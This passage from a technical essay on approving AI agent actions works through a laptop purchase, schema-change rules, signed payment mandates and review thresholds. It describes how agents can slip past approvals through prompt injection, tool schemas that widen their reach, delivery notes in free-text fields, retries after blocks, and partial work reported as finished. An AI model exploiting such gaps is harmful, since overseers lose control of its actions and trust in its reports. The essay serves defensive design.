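A policy can fix a list of details that must stay the same, so nobody has to guess what the manager had in mind. The list names the authority-bearing fields, which determine what the agent acts on, who receives it, on whose behalf the action runs, or how it runs. For the laptop order, these might be the model, quantity, price, supplier, delivery address and bank account. The manager can read the list before she approves the order, and software can quickly check whether any of the values have changed. The quotation number is not on the list, so the supplier can reissue the quotation under a new number without her having to review the order again.

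The best evidence on lists comes from a study of conditions. Conditions have the same weakness as fields, because somebody has to think of them all. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested 16 computing operations, such as deleting a file or giving someone access, on a working database. They introduced changes after the agent read the data but before it acted, some of which made the action unsafe and some of which were harmless.

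One experiment compared three checks. The broadest blocked the action after any change in the system that advanced a shared counter. A narrower one blocked it if the version number of the relevant record had changed, and the narrowest tested only a list of conditions for that operation. Each check was tested on 1,600 harmless changes. The system-wide check blocked the action in every case, the version check in 80% of cases, and the list of conditions in none. None of the three checks let through an unsafe action that the listed conditions covered.

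Zheng and colleagues then tested five hazards that were not on the list. In one, an approval expired after the agent had read it. In another, a new job started using a file that the agent was about to delete. The list of conditions let all five through in every trial. The version check stopped three and missed the two in which the change was in a different record.

Leaving a condition off the list also mattered more in some cases than in others. Without the condition on policy, every policy change got through. Leaving out the condition on data integrity let nothing extra through, because another condition happened to cover the same cases. A person reading the list could not easily have predicted which omission would be serious.

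A named condition does have a practical advantage when it blocks an action, because the agent can be told what failed. Agents that were told only that the version had changed, and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data, made another unsafe attempt after 48.2% of blocks. The rate fell to 26.6% when they saw the current data, and to 1.6% when the message also named the failed condition and the value found. These results come from small, openly available models. The software would have blocked the repeated attempts anyway, so the benefit is fewer pointless requests.

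### The newer laptop and the new bank account

The newer laptop is hard to handle with a list of authority-bearing fields. If the list includes the model, every substitution goes back to the manager, even when the maker has only renamed the same machine. If it doesn't, any laptop at €900 can replace the one she chose. A longer list could name the memory, screen size and operating system instead of the model, but it would still miss requirements no one had written down, such as compatibility with the company's docking stations.

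The counterfactual test is the right one for the laptop, and the answer depends on her reasons. She would probably accept the model's successor if she picked the model because it was the cheapest with enough memory, but probably refuse it if the company's repair contract covers only the named model. An agent that knows only that the successor is newer and costs the same could easily conclude that she would be pleased. If she had written "any model the repair contract covers" when she approved the order, a program could check the substitution without guessing.

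The list works better for the bank account. The account determines who receives €18,000, so any new number goes back for review, however good the explanation is. This works only if the field contains the account number itself and not the words "the account on file".

The counterfactual test can go badly wrong here. The manager would have approved the new account if the supplier really had moved to another bank, but not if a fraudster had supplied the details. The agent has to know which is true to apply the test, and a review is supposed to find that out. An agent that assumes the new details are genuine will decide that the change is immaterial. The banking federation's argument about grocery bills had the same flaw.

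We can repair the test by asking what the manager would have done if she had known only that the account had changed. She would have stopped and phoned the supplier. A change is then material if she would have wanted to look into it, even if she would have approved it in the end. This test correctly treats the new bank account as material, but it also catches more of the small changes. She might well want to look into a newer model, and perhaps a price of €915, so the company would soon be asking her nearly as often as under exact matching.

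The two tests therefore suit different details. A list is better for the bank account, because a wrong guess could do serious harm and the manager's reasons for buying laptops don't help judge whether the account is genuine. For the laptop model, her reasons matter a great deal, so a condition based on them will work better than comparing names alone, if someone has recorded those reasons.

A list is also more reliable for stopping an order than for clearing one. A change to a listed field is enough reason to ask again, but the order may still contain something new when no listed field has changed. The added courier charge alters none of the six fields above. To catch it, the check also has to treat any detail that wasn't in the approved order as a change.

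Even then, a list records only that a field has changed, so it treats an order for 19 laptops the same as an order for 21. Both quantities differ from the 20 the manager approved, but only the larger order buys a laptop she hadn't agreed to.

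## Changes that only narrow what was approved

A policy could allow the order for 19 laptops without a new review, on the principle that an agent may always do less than it has permission to do. The principle works well for permissions, where it has a short proof. It is less reliable for actions, because carrying out only part of an approved action can do more harm than completing it.

### The inclusion test

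A change to an approved action passes the inclusion test if the approval already covered every effect the changed action can have. Let E(a) be the set of effects an action a can have. A change from the approved action a₀ to a new action a₁ passes when E(a₁) ⊆ E(a₀), meaning that every effect in E(a₁) is also in E(a₀). A change that passes is called a narrowing. A change that adds even one effect outside E(a₀) is a widening, however many other effects it removes. Swapping the laptop named in the approval for the newer model is therefore a widening, because the approval didn't cover the newer model.

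Whether an order for 19 laptops passes when 20 were approved depends on how the company lists effects. If it lists each laptop as a separate purchase, all 19 purchases are among the approved 20 and the order passes. If it lists "an order for 20 laptops" as one effect, an order for 19 is a different effect and fails. EffectGuard uses the first method and EffectMatch the second. Listing effects separately allows more harmless changes, but the test then cannot detect when one is missing.

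An agent may amend an action several times before it runs. Suppose each version passes the test against the one before it, up to a final version aₙ. The final version still cannot have an effect outside the original approval:

1. Take any effect that aₙ can have.
2. Because aₙ passed against the previous version, the previous version could have that effect too.
3. The same reasoning applies to each earlier version in turn.
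4. After n steps it reaches a₀, so the approval covered the effect.

However many narrowing changes are made in a row, the result stays within what was approved. A rule that allowed small changes in any direction would not guarantee this, because many small changes can add up to a large one. The proof assumes that only the final version runs, not the approved action as well.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the test to an agent's permissions. A language model lists the tool calls a task needs and revises the list as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then checks whether the new list allows any call that the old one did not. If it does, the revision needs approval. Otherwise it takes effect at once. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, which includes sending a summary on the messaging service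 Slack. Adding permission to post on Slack widens the agent's permissions and needs approval, but restricting posts to the user once the agent has learned their Slack name only narrows them, so it takes effect without approval.

Only 6% of the revisions needed approval on AgentDojo, a set of simulated everyday tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. But the test automatically accepted every widening, so the drop does not show how much a real approval step would add.

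### Revisions the proof does not cover

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proves a similar result for what it calls a delegation envelope, the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action is inside the envelope if it fits the request, rests on permitted evidence, follows a permitted method, and is within the agent's authority. In the paper's example, an agent may rebook an employee's trip on its own if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same, and the extra fare is no more than 200.

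The proposition assumes a fixed set of possible actions. If each revised condition implies the condition it replaces, the new envelope lies inside the old one. For example, if the company cuts the fare limit to 100, any flight that meets the new limit also meets the old one.

The proposition does not hold for revisions that add actions, roles or tools, or that split a coarse action into safer parts. Adding a tool that books hotels creates actions that the old conditions did not cover, so tightening the fare limit at the same time does not make the whole revision a narrowing. A company might also split "rebook the trip" into "hold a fare" and "buy a ticket", and let the agent do only the first. The agent now has less power, but "hold a fare" was not a separate action before, so there is nothing to compare it with. Armesto and Kolb treat such changes as revisions of the envelope that need their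 own decision.

Splitting the laptop purchase into two orders has the same problem. Each order for ten is smaller than the approved order, but the manager approved one order, and two orders may bring two delivery charges or two invoices. Armesto and Kolb's second proposition is that an organisation may prohibit a combination of steps that it permits separately. For example, it may allow one person to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but not to do both for the same payment.

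The paper is conceptual and has no data. Its propositions are simple logic and don't need any, but it is an open question whether organisations can write down all four conditions accurately enough to use them. Both authors are executives at a company that builds agent systems of this kind.

### When an approved tool changes

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) applies the inclusion test to changes in the tools a user has approved, rather than to changes in single actions. It deals with tools in the Model Context Protocol, where an outside server publishes each tool with a schema, a formal description of the values a call may contain. After the user approves a tool, the server's developers keep releasing new versions.

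A tool from the Desktop Commander server runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34 it accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other input. Version 0.1.35 also accepted the name of a shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but a user who had restricted the permitted commands with one shell in mind no longer knew what those commands could do, because the agent could now choose a different shell.

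Developers normally check whether an update is backward compatible, meaning that every old call remains valid. If S is the set of calls the old version accepts and S′ the set the new version accepts, compatibility requires S ⊆ S′. An approval is safe to carry over if the new version allows nothing extra, which is roughly S′ ⊆ S. An update that adds an option can therefore pass the compatibility test and still need a new approval.

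The second test is only roughly S′ ⊆ S because calls can leave values out. Ameur and colleagues therefore compare effective values. A field's effective value is the value in the call if there is one, otherwise the default in the schema, and otherwise a special mark meaning that the server decides. Their rule then works as follows:

1. Suspend the tool if the server's identity has changed, if the user's software has reclassified a field as harmless, or if the tool has lost its read-only label or gained a label that warns of wider effects.
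2. If the schema is the same as before, keep the approval.
3. If the old schema makes some fields depend on others, or contains a reference that the software cannot resolve, suspend the tool.
4. Compare the remaining fields one by one. Suspend the tool if a field is new where the old version rejected unknown fields, accepts more values than before, has become optional or has a new default. Also suspend it if a required field has disappeared, or if the tool now accepts fields that its schema does not list.
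5. If nothing has triggered a suspension, carry the approval over to the new version.

When the rule suspends a tool, the user can approve the new version, tighten the restrictions on its use, or refuse it. By default, the rule treats every field as authority-bearing, because a field's name doesn't reliably show what the field does. Users can mark fields such as page numbers as harmless to avoid some suspensions.

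Ameur and colleagues verified that the chain property carries over, using Coq, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The proof assumes that each comparison between two versions is correct, but the program that makes those comparisons has only been tested, not proven correct.

### Fields that depend on each other

The third step catches widenings that checking each field separately can miss. Suppose a tool requires either a file's identifier or its full path, and an update makes both optional. The old version already let the agent omit either one as long as it gave the other, so checking each field separately shows nothing new. But the agent can now omit both, in which case the server decides which file to use.

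Checking each value separately is enough only if the approval covers every combination of the permitted values, and purchase approvals often don't. Suppose the manager accepts the named model at €900 or last year's model at €700. An order for last year's model at €900 would pass both checks, even though she never agreed to that combination.

A similar problem arises in European patent law, where the owner of a granted patent may restrict its claims but not extend them. According to the European Patent Office's guidance on *Article 123(3) EPC*, other firms must be able to trust that the protection will not grow. Yet in *T 2017/07 (Hair dye composition/KAO)* (2009), one of the office's boards of appeal held that restricting one ingredient can extend a claim.

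For example, a patent might claim any dye "comprising" 1–5% alcohol. The word "comprising" allows other ingredients, but a dye with 13% alcohol is outside the claim. If the owner replaces "alcohol" with "ethanol", the limit applies only to ethanol, so a dye with 3% ethanol and 10% of another alcohol, which was outside the claim, is now inside it. In a later decision, T 999/10, which the EPO also summarises, the board accepted a way to avoid this problem by keeping the original limit and adding the new one.

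The same precaution applies to an order that allows "extra charges up to €20". If the agent changes this to "courier charges up to €20", the wording is more specific, but other extra charges no longer have a limit. Changing it to "extra charges up to €20, and only for couriers" would actually narrow the order. Any rule that allows narrowing changes should therefore require the agent to keep the old limits when it adds new ones.

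### What the SchemaCaps pilot found

Ameur and colleagues tested the rule on 604 releases of 39 public servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They found 1,197 cases in which a tool's schema changed from one release to the next. Of these, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of the 580 widened something.

Most of the 412 were probably minor, because the count includes every kind of field. When the researchers looked only at fields that carry authority, they found at least 76 compatible changes that added or widened one. These were concentrated in a few servers. A program that labelled changes by field name had flagged 84, 62 of them in just two servers. The researchers also decided themselves which fields carried authority. The pilot shows that compatible updates do widen permissions in real software, but it cannot show how common this is across all servers.

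The number of new approvals varied widely between rules:

| Rule for keeping an approval | New approvals needed | Compatible widenings let through |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and description both unchanged | 2,004 | 0 |
| Schema unchanged | 1,197 | 0 |
| Old calls still valid | 617 | 412 |
| SchemaCaps, treating every field as authority-bearing | 645 | 0 |

SchemaCaps needed only 28 more approvals than the compatibility rule, but the two required approval for different changes. The compatibility rule requires a new approval for updates that break old calls, including 333 that only narrowed the tool. SchemaCaps allows nearly all updates that only narrow the tool and requires a new approval for those that widen it. It needed about half as many approvals as a rule that ends the approval after any schema change. The study had no real users, so nobody knows how many of the 645 requests users would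 have found unnecessary. Ameur and colleagues warn that 645 requests are still enough to encourage people to approve without reading.

The researchers tested an earlier version of the rule on 600 artificial schema changes, 330 of which widened a tool's authority. It let 27 of the 330 through, and 24 of those had removed a field that was required or had a default. Removing such a field widens the tool's authority, even though it looks like a narrowing, because the server then decides the value. If an update removed the delivery address field from a purchasing tool, for example, the supplier's system would choose where to send the laptops. The program that audited the pilot had the same fault, so it could not have detected the problem. The corrected rule let through none of the 330, and none of the 333 widenings in a second batch, but it also sent back 123 of the 270 changes in the first batch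 that widened nothing.

No rule of this kind can detect a change in a server's behaviour if the schema stays the same. In a staged test of such a change, every rule tested kept the approval, including the one that ends it after any change to the schema. SchemaCaps is slightly weaker here than that stricter rule, which would trigger a review of a new release that narrows the schema and also changes the tool's behaviour. SchemaCaps would let the approval stand.

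Existing products check less than this. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products that connect agents to tools or scan those tools for risks. They could establish how six of them behave, and none of the six requires a new approval when a schema widens, although one has an optional setting that reports any change.

### Edited plans

The inclusion test can also help with a plan such as "equip 20 new staff in Lyon", which exact matching cannot handle, but someone must first turn the plan into a structured description of what the agent may do. Zhu and Wang (2026) call this description a root task contract in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*. It lists the permitted sequences of effects, the states that must never occur, the resources the agent may use, the obligations it must meet and the conditions for calling the task complete. The person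 in charge approves the contract, and the agent may then add to its plan or replace or delegate parts of it.

An edited plan passes if its goal and the contract both already allowed every sequence of effects it could still produce. Zhu and Wang write this test as K_Δ ⊆ K_p ∩ t⁻¹L_C. K_Δ is the set of continuations the edited plan allows, and K_p is the set its goal allows. L_C is the set of whole sequences the contract permits, t is the sequence of steps already taken, and t⁻¹L_C is the set of continuations that, added to t, form a sequence in L_C.

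Whether an action is safe can depend on the steps already taken. In the paper's example, an agent may select an unreviewed version of some software, record a review of it, and direct the company's customers to that version. Each step is permitted by itself, but if the agent drops the review, the remaining two steps give customers unreviewed software. Removing the step therefore widens what was approved, because the contract never permitted the shorter sequence.

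The inclusion test does not stop an agent from abandoning a plan halfway. The contract permits the beginning of every permitted sequence, since the agent has to pass through it, so the first half of a permitted plan always passes the test. Zhu and Wang therefore add two requirements. An edit may not drop an obligation unless there is independent evidence that the agent has met it, and completing the edited plan must still achieve the goal it belongs to. An agent may cancel part of a plan, but cancelling does not count as completing it. These requirements prevent the agent from presenting unfinished work as finished, but they do not force it to finish the work.

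Zhu and Wang tested the system on 48 matched pairs of constructed cases, with one harmless case and one departure from the contract in each pair. The system completed all 48 harmless cases and stopped all 48 departures. A simple list of permitted actions let the agent reach a forbidden state in 33 of the 48 departures. A stronger baseline, which checked whole sequences but not resources or outdated approvals, allowed no forbidden states but let 11 departures through.

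These results show that the software follows its own rules on small, fully specified tasks. The contracts were artificial, and the 96 cases had only 25 distinct structures. The system also has to list a plan's possible futures, and it allows at most 256 for each goal. Equipping 20 people from a catalogue of thousands of items would quickly exceed that limit unless the contract grouped similar purchases.

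### When doing less does more harm

Shi and colleagues justify their treatment of permissions in one line: "Narrowing is safe, since it only removes permissions". This is largely right for permissions the agent has not yet used. If the purchasing agent loses access to a supplier's website, it may fail to buy the laptops, but losing access does not make it buy or send anything. Running an action, however, changes the world, and running only part of it can leave things in a state that nobody approved.

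The order for 19 laptops is the mildest case. If 20 people start work, one will have no computer. The manager can borrow a laptop or buy one elsewhere if she knows the order was short. If the agent reports only that the order went through, she may not find out until the first morning. The agent also cannot order the missing laptop on its own, because the smaller order has used up the approval.

A smaller quantity can also undermine the reason for the approval. The manager may have accepted €900 because only this supplier could deliver 20 laptops by 12 June. If the order shrinks to five, a cheaper supplier might be able to deliver in time. The EU's Court of Justice accepted similar reasoning in *Finn Frogne A/S v Rigspolitiet ved Center for Beredskabskommunikation*, where a Danish public body and its supplier had settled a dispute over a communications system by reducing the contract. The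 court held that a material change to a public contract requires a new tender even when it settles a dispute, and that a reduction can be material. The law firm Michelmores explains that a smaller contract might have attracted more bidders.

Stopping a database migration halfway is much worse. Suppose the company approves moving 10,000 supplier records into a new format, and the agent stops after 5,000. Every change it made was approved, so a test that checks effects record by record would allow the partial migration. But the purchasing software can read only one format at a time, so it can't read half the supplier records, and the company would have been better off with no migration at all. A test that compared end states would reject the partial migration, because the company approved a database entirely in the new format.

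Several systems deal with this by treating a group of changes as a unit. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out that agent software commonly treats each step as final once the tool has replied, so a fault midway can leave partial effects. Atomix groups effects that must either all happen or not happen at all, and delays those that can wait. If the group fails, it cancels the delayed effects and tries to reverse the rest. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) makes changes on a separate copy and holds outgoing messages until the software has checked the whole task. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) requires the finished work to meet the task's conditions, and otherwise undoes it or compensates for it.

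Any of these designs would prevent an agent from dropping half the migration and treating the change as a narrowing. But someone still has to specify which changes belong together, and software cannot reverse everything. Atomix, for example, can keep an irreversible action from being released too early only if someone has correctly classified it as irreversible.

If a manager approves an €80 refund for a faulty keyboard and the agent sends €50, the company spends less than she allowed but still owes the customer €30. If the agent also closes the complaint, nobody at the company has a reason to look at it again. The manager approved settling a debt, which a part payment does not do. Zhu and Wang's rule on obligations would catch this if the contract listed the full €80 as owed.

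In a sale, lowering the price widens what was approved. Suppose the manager approves selling 20 old laptops for €300 each, and the agent accepts €250. The company receives €1,000 less than the manager approved. If the approval says "at least €300", the inclusion test correctly rejects the change because €250 isn't covered, but a rule that lets any amount fall would wrongly allow it. A purchase order and a sales order may both have a field called "unit price", so software can't determine which direction is safe from the field's name or numeric type. Someone has to record whether the company pays or receives the amount.

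### Which direction is safe

The safe direction depends on what a detail does in the action:

| Detail | Change that stays within the approval | When to ask anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, files and recipients the agent may use | Removing some | The removal would interrupt work that must finish |
| Price the company pays | Lower | The goods or terms change too |
| Price the company receives | Higher | The buyer or terms change too |
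| Quantity bought | Lower | The items are needed together, or the quantity was a reason for the choice |
| Limits and checks on the action | Adding some | The new limit replaces an old one |
| Refund or other sum owed | None | Always |
| Bank account, address or model | None | Always |
| Steps that only work together | None | Always |

If the manager would have refused part of an action on its own, her approval covers only the whole action. She would refuse half a migration, because the halfway state is worse than either the start or the end. She would also refuse a refund that leaves the customer with a valid claim. She might accept 19 of the 20 laptops, since one person waiting is better than 20 waiting, unless all 20 need them for the same training course. Software can't infer this from the order, but she can add a short note when she approves it, such as "all 20 or none" or "at least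 18". If the record has no such note, the safer default is to treat linked changes to a shared system as all or nothing. A partial delivery of separate items can go ahead, as long as the agent tells her about it immediately.

Of the seven possible changes to the laptop order, only the reduced quantity passes the inclusion test. The new bank account correctly fails, but the price of €915 also fails, because the manager approved no price above €900.

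## Changes within limits approved in advance

The manager could have agreed to a higher price in advance. If she had written "up to €918 per laptop" on the approval screen, the agent could have paid €915 without asking her again. The order would still cost more than the one she saw, but no more than she had allowed. The European Banking Authority's ceiling for card payments of unknown size works the same way.

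### What an approver can leave open

A free field is a detail that the approver expressly leaves open within a stated limit, such as a delivery date "on or before 12 June". A tolerance is how far a value may move from the approved one without a new review, such as 2% above €900. The manager would write a free field into one order, while the company could set a tolerance once for all its orders. A tolerance is more convenient, but it is weaker evidence that the approver of a given order agreed to the change, because that approver may never have thought about price changes.

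Tolerances work best for details such as prices and quantities, where a small change in the value usually changes the effect only slightly. They don't suit bank account numbers, because a number that differs by one digit belongs to another customer or to nobody. For details like account numbers or product models, an approver who wants some flexibility has to list the acceptable values, such as the named laptop model and its successor.

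A longer list can also raise the amount at risk. Dakota's API documentation describes a payment service in which each payee on a signed mandate can have a separate budget. Adding a payee then raises the total the agent can spend, even though no amount on the mandate has changed. Dakota therefore accepts a new payee only if the mandate also limits the total amount or the number of payments in a given period. It treats swapping one payee for another as an addition because the new payee starts with an unspent budget. Removing a payee is always allowed.

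The approver can also limit how many times the agent may use the approval, and for how long. If the approval has no expiry date, the agent could place the laptop order in December at up to €918, by which time the same model might sell for €700.

Under limits approved in advance, details that nobody mentioned must stay as they were in the approved order. Under a general permission, such as when the manager clicks "always allow" for the purchasing tool, the agent may fill in those details as it likes. The approval gives each detail i a set of permitted values Aᵢ, which contains only the approved value for most details and a range or list of values for a free field. An action may run if every detail has a value in its set, the agent has uses left and the approval has not expired.

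### A grant with almost everything fixed

Kodathala and colleagues build this into their approval gateway as a grant. A user who approves an action can tick "allow similar", which lets the agent carry out more actions like it. The gateway writes the terms of the grant from the approved action, without input from the agent, and the user's phone signs them together with the approval. An amount may vary up to a cap and free text may vary up to a length limit, but every other detail, including recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses, must keep its approved value. Each grant also has a maximum number of uses, a maximum total and an expiry time, and it works for only one tool in one session.

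For the laptop company, such a grant would keep the supplier, model, quantity, address and bank account fixed, but it would not necessarily allow the price rise. In the version that Kodathala and colleagues verified mathematically, each later payment is capped at the amount the user originally approved, so the agent could pay €885 per laptop but not €915. That version does allow repeat orders, within limits on the number of uses and the total amount spent. To allow the price rise on a single purchase, a company needs a cap above the approved price and a limit of one use.

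The proof shows that every action under a grant uses the tool and recipient the user approved and stays within the approved amount, and that the agent can't exceed the permitted number of uses. It assumes that the user decides from the actual details rather than the agent's description. It doesn't cover the free text, which could matter in a purchase. If the order has a field for delivery notes and the agent writes "leave at the warehouse if the office is closed", the address field stays the same but the laptops may end up somewhere else. A length limit doesn't prevent this. It is safer to let the agent write freely only in fields that nobody acts on, such as an internal reference.

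### Attentive and careless approvers

A user who gives a grant decides on several actions at once, so a mistake in that decision has more consequences. Kodathala and colleagues tested this effect with simulated approvers, comparing a version of the system that offered grants with one that did not. In the relevant scenario, the agent tried to send something to a recipient the user had not approved.

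| Simulated approver | Wrong recipient succeeded without grants | Wrong recipient succeeded with grants |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive: reads the main details but sometimes misses a difference | 20% | 0% |
| Careless: sometimes approves without reading | 30% | 70% |

Without a grant, each request went as an ordinary prompt to the attentive approver, who sometimes missed a changed recipient. A grant locks in the recipient, so software compares the addresses and does not overlook a changed letter. The careless approver did worse with grants, because approving one without reading it also approved its later uses. If the action the user approves has the wrong recipient, the grant locks in that recipient.

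The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the attentive approver's improvement was from four successes to none. No people took part, and the researchers chose how often the simulated approvers would slip. The careless one approved without reading 30% of the time, the same as its failure rate without grants.

The reduction in prompts is also unproven. In a separate simulation based on the everyday tasks in AgentDojo, grants made no difference because none of the tasks repeated a similar action. Real approvers may also behave more like the careless model than a company would like, given how many of Anthropic's testers accepted a dangerous command. An approval screen that offers a grant should therefore show the most the user could be agreeing to, such as "one order, up to €918 per laptop, €18,360 in total, until Friday".

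### Signing limits for a later purchase

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, in September 2025. Its approvals take the form of mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay. A closed mandate covers one finished order. An open mandate sets limits for an order that does not exist yet. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets an agent buy something in the user's absence as follows:

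1. The agent drafts two open mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment.
2. A trusted screen, which may not use a language model, shows the limits to the user, who signs them.
3. The agent later puts together an order with a merchant, and the merchant signs its final terms.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order with its own key and presents them together with the user's open ones.
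5. The merchant checks the order against each limit on the goods. The company that supplies the payment credentials checks the payment against each limit on the payment, and so does the card network if there is one. They must all use ordinary code for this, even if a language model handles their other communication.
6. If a check fails, whoever made the check returns an error and the purchase does not go ahead.

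AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on the amount, payee, payment method and payment date. The user can also limit the frequency, number and total amount of repeated payments. There are fewer limits on the goods. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines a list of permitted merchants and a list of acceptable items with a required quantity. In its sample purchase, the user lets the agent buy one pair of a named limited-edition shoe for up to $200, and the agent finds the shoes for $199. The sample mandates last one hour, in line with AP2's recommendation to set the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the task.

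Suppose the purchasing manager signed open mandates for 20 laptops of the named model or its successor, from the named supplier, for at most €18,360. With only AP2's built-in limits, the seven changes to her order would have these results:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| 19 laptops | Fails, because the order must contain exactly 20 |
| €915 per laptop | Passes, at €18,300 |
| Newer model | Passes, because it is on her list |
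| Another delivery address | Passes, because no limit refers to the address |
| New bank account | Passes, because the mandate identifies the supplier only by an identifier, a name and a website |
| Added courier charge | Fails as a separate item, but passes as part of a total of up to €18,360 |
| Two orders that together make up the 20 | Fails, because neither contains 20 laptops |

The mandate blocks the order for 19 laptops but allows delivery to another address, which is the reverse of what most companies would want. The new account is less of a concern when the company pays by card, because the agent doesn't supply the supplier's account number. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, so a company could close the address gap by adding one, but it would have to notice the gap first. Kodathala and colleagues' grant avoids the problem because every detail must stay the same unless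 the grant allows it to change.

A correct limit can still fail if people and software read it in different units. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. Software that read this as cents would refuse nearly every purchase, while reading cents as dollars would raise the limit a hundredfold. The approval screen should therefore show the unit and take the limit from the same stored value that the software will enforce.

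### When the user has to sign again

While an open mandate is valid, the agent can try different orders without going back to the user. If a merchant rejects an order, the agent can adjust it and present the mandate again, but it must wait for the rejection first, because otherwise it could complete two purchases under one mandate. AP2 makes the shopping agent responsible for following this rule, although it also treats that agent as a potential attacker. To enforce the rule, the companies that check the mandates would have to keep their own records of earlier uses.

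The user has to return if the mandate expires or the agent cannot find an order within the limits. The merchant or the company that supplies the payment credentials can also send an `unresolved_constraint` error, which brings the user back to approve the finished order. A merchant might do this if it isn't sure it can meet the user's request, for example because the user did not name a specific product.

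This last rule is useful for vague limits. If the manager had approved "20 laptops suitable for office work", the supplier could ask her if it was unsure what she would accept. But a supplier that wants the sale has a reason to interpret the words generously, so the company should write limits that a program can check instead of relying on the supplier to ask.

### Planned changes to medical software

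Medical regulators have a similar problem with devices that use AI, because manufacturers keep improving the software after the regulator has authorised it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again for each one (Federal Register, 2024).

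A plan has three required parts:

1. The description of modifications sets out the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, including how it will manage data, retrain the software and measure performance.
3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and their effect on the device.

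According to Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications*, a plan should contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. "Improve accuracy over time" would not meet that description.

According to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, the exemption covers only changes that the plan contemplates and that the manufacturer makes in the way the plan describes. A change that the plan doesn't mention is outside it, and so is a planned change made without the planned tests. In either case, the manufacturer has to follow the ordinary rules, which may require a new application.

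FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on 18 August 2025. It replaced a December 2024 edition and keeps the same three parts. Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable. Other countries may adopt similar schemes, since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for them. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* describes these principles.

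Purchase approvals usually lack a protocol. A tolerance limits how far a value may move but doesn't specify what the agent must check before moving it. This hardly matters for a price, since the agent has only the new price to check, but it matters a great deal for the newer laptop. The manager could allow the substitution if the maker lists the newer laptop as the replacement, the repair contract names it and the price is no higher. The agent would have to attach the contract's list of covered models to the approval record. Without that list, the substitution would go back to her.

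The comparison is imperfect because FDA reviewers examine the plan for a product that may stay on the market for years, while the manager may spend a minute on an order. She is unlikely to write a protocol for each purchase, but the company could write one for each common kind of substitution and let her choose whether to apply it.

### When another review is worth its cost

A company that sets a tolerance is deciding that some reviews cost more than they save. Let p be the chance that the manager would refuse the altered order, L the loss from running an order she would have refused, and C the cost of asking her, including her time and the delay. If she always spots a bad order, asking her again is worthwhile when p × L > C.

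All the inputs in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works:

| Change | Chance of refusal (p) | Loss (L) | Expected loss (p × L) | Cost of review (C) | Ask again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise of up to 2% | 3% | €360 | €10.80 | €15 | No |
| New bank account | 1% | €18,000 | €180 | €15 | Yes |

The manager is three times as likely to refuse the price rise as the change of bank account, but the change of bank account needs the review because the possible loss is 50 times as large. The company does not need precise probabilities for this. At these costs, a review pays for itself only if she would refuse more than one in 24 such price rises, or more than one in 1,200 such changes of bank account.

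A tired or careless manager will miss some of the orders that she would have refused after a proper reading. If she catches only a fraction d of them, the expected saving from a review falls to d × p × L. If d were 5%, about the refusal rate late in the sessions in Anthropic's experiment, reviewing the new account would save €9 on average, less than the €15 the review costs. The expected loss without a review is still €180, so the company should not let the change through but use a better check, such as phoning the supplier on a number it already has.

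### When someone chooses the change

The calculation assumes that changes happen by accident and at a steady rate. But suppliers and fraudsters can choose their changes, and they will choose differently once they know which ones go through without a review.

If the chance of refusal is 3% and a review costs €15, the formula allows any price rise of up to €500 per order, because 3% of €500 is €15. A supplier that discovers this can add €25 to the price of every laptop. The manager would refuse nearly all these increases if she saw them, so p, the chance of refusal, is now close to 100% and the expected loss is close to €500 per order. The 3% applied to price rises before the rule existed, and the rule gave the supplier a reason to raise its prices.

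The danger is clearer with changes to the bank account. Suppose only one in 2,000 account changes in the company's records was fraudulent. The expected loss is then €9, so the formula allows new accounts without a review. Fraudsters then have an incentive to send the company new account details. The recorded rate may also be low because of the reviews that the company is about to stop.

The limit therefore has to cap the loss itself. The company can set it by asking how much it would lose if someone who wanted its money chose every change. Under the 2% tolerance, it would lose at most €360 per order, even if its estimate of p is wrong. A tolerance can't limit the loss this way for the bank account, because any change to the account puts the whole €18,000 at risk. This is a good reason for Kodathala and colleagues' rule that accounts and recipients can never change without a new review.

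Applied strictly, this argument would allow almost no price changes without a new review either. If p is 100%, asking again is worthwhile whenever the loss exceeds €15, which is 75 cents per laptop. A company that allows €360 is relying on something else to keep suppliers honest, such as their wish to keep its business or a monthly check for suppliers that always charge the maximum. That may be reasonable with an established supplier, but it is much less so with a new one.

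It helps if the supplier does not know the limit. AP2 puts the maximum payment in the payment mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the payment. The merchant receives the mandate for the goods. This separation is incomplete because AP2 also allows a merchant to process its own payments. A regular supplier could also work out the limit from the prices the company accepts over time.

Another weakness of percentage limits is that the permitted loss grows with the size of the order. A 2% tolerance allows €360 on this purchase but €36,000 on one worth €1.8 million. Adding a fixed cap solves this, for example "2% or €360, whichever is lower".

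### Limits that combine

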